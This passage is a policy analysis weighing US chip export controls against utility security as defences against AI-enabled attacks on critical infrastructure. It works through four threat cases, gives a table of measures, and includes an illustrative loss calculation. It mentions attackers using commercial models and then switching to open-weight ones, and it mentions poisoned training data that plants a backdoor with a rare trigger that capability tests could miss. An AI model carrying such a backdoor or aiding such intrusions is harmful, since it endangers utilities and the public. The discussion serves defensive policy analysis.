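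Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that chokepoints may no longer decide who leads in AI. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The article acknowledges that export controls still impose costs and delays, particularly on chipmaking equipment. However, it is mostly about leadership. Even if a country lost its lead, its controls could still delay a dangerous capability by several months.

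The figure for Qwen matters to infrastructure for a different reason, which is that many of those 200,000 models could inherit the same flaw from it. Models built on a popular American model would carry the same risk.

### Four cases

*An intruder uses a commercial US model.* The attacker at Monterrey used Claude and GPT models that ran on their providers' computers, so limits on exporting chips were irrelevant. The November rule doesn't help either, because it covers companies from restricted countries and large amounts of compute. The AI company can ban the account, but the attacker may then switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. A good password on the gateway works against an attacker using either kind of model. Monitoring by the AI companies and ordinary security at the utility therefore suit this case better than hardware controls.

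The compute-first view is strongest when a state runs its own models at scale, because chip controls can delay those models and limit how many copies the country runs. But a government can give its attackers priority for scarce chips. Republic World reports that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and the campaign in the earlier 750-agent example would need less than a tenth of one company's supply. Chip controls would therefore probably help mainly by delaying what the agents can do, rather than by limiting their number.

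If someone poisons a data source, the model can learn the wrong thing even when the developer has lawful chips in an approved location. No chip control prevents this, which makes it the clearest support for the Atlantic Council's view. Gupta and Reddie's tests might detect a dangerous general ability, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Chip controls do not prevent a bad update from a shared supplier, and they could make dependence on a few suppliers slightly worse. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the licence for five of the newly covered countries if they report monthly. A local cloud company in Brazil has no such exemption, so Brazilian utilities could have fewer independent providers to choose from.

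The times below are rough judgements about when each measure could begin to have an effect.

| Case | Measures that reach it | How soon | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder with a commercial US model | Monitoring and banning accounts | Hours to weeks after the misuse starts | AI company |
| | Strong passwords, a second login factor and fewer exposed controllers | Days to months | Utility and its contractors |
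| State with its own models | Limits on buying and renting chips | Months to years, since delivered chips keep working | Commerce, chipmakers, data centres and allied governments |
| | Protection of model weights | Months for basic measures, years against the most capable states | AI developers |
| | Separate networks and practised manual operation | Months | Utility |
| Poisoned data source | Data screening and provenance records | Before the next training run | Developers and data suppliers |
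| | Fixed limits outside the model | Weeks | Utility and equipment supplier |
| Failed shared supplier | Staged updates | Weeks | Supplier |
| | Manual operation or a truly independent second supplier | Months | Utility, with pressure from its regulator |

The table lists chip limits in only one of the four cases and work at the utility in all four. That count alone doesn't make the utility's work more valuable, because the state case could cause far more harm than the other three combined. The comparison also depends on utilities doing the work, and advocates of a compute-first approach can fairly object that many have not.

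### Do the two agendas compete?

Chip controls and defences against these threats probably compete for money less than the debate suggests. The costs of chip controls fall mainly on companies that lose sales or have to investigate their customers. Nvidia's lost sales in China don't reduce what a waterworks can spend on finding modems. Different agencies also do the work, with BIS handling export licences and CISA, the EPA and FERC dealing with the security of services.

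Competition for staff is more likely within each agenda than between the two. BIS had to review H200 sales, negotiate with Anthropic over its models and enforce the November rule in the same year. At a small utility, one person may be responsible for passwords, AI policy and incident reports, and an export lawyer would not be much help with any of these tasks.

Political attention is harder to divide. The three chip bills are in a defence package that Congress passes every year, where they compete with other proposals for lawmakers' time. According to Eastland, Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against one of his earlier chip bills. Few water utilities could lobby that heavily for or against a rule on pump controllers. But Congress can take an interest in both subjects. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed a group to assess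 AI incidents, and that Democrats plan to investigate both chip exports and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

Export rules can take effect much faster than incident-reporting rules. Commerce released its remote-access rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, while CISA's incident-reporting rule was still under review. Attention explains part of the difference, but CISA must also consult the public before its rule takes effect, while BIS says in its January rule that export rules are exempt from this usual requirement.

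Chip controls and the defence of critical infrastructure sometimes require the same work. A data centre that has to find out who really owns its customers for an export licence may also learn who is renting its computers to attack a utility. Better protection for model weights would serve both aims.

A numerical ranking would have to compare the losses that each measure prevents. Neither Just Security nor Graylin and Rosenwasser attempt this, and the American sector assessments, which GAO found incomplete, do not supply the infrastructure half of the comparison. The structure of the calculation is simple, however. Suppose chip controls reduce the expected loss from state campaigns by 30% and have no effect on other losses, while better security at utilities reduces every kind of loss by 10% (both figures are invented). Then

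loss prevented by chip controls = 30% × share of losses caused by state campaigns

and chip controls prevent more only if state campaigns cause more than a third of all expected losses. If utilities could achieve a 20% reduction, the share would have to exceed two-thirds. A full comparison would also include the cost of each measure and the other purposes of chip controls, such as slowing China's military modernisation.

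An analyst would find it hard to say whether the true share is above or below one-third, because no public case yet involves both confirmed use of AI and known damage to a plant.
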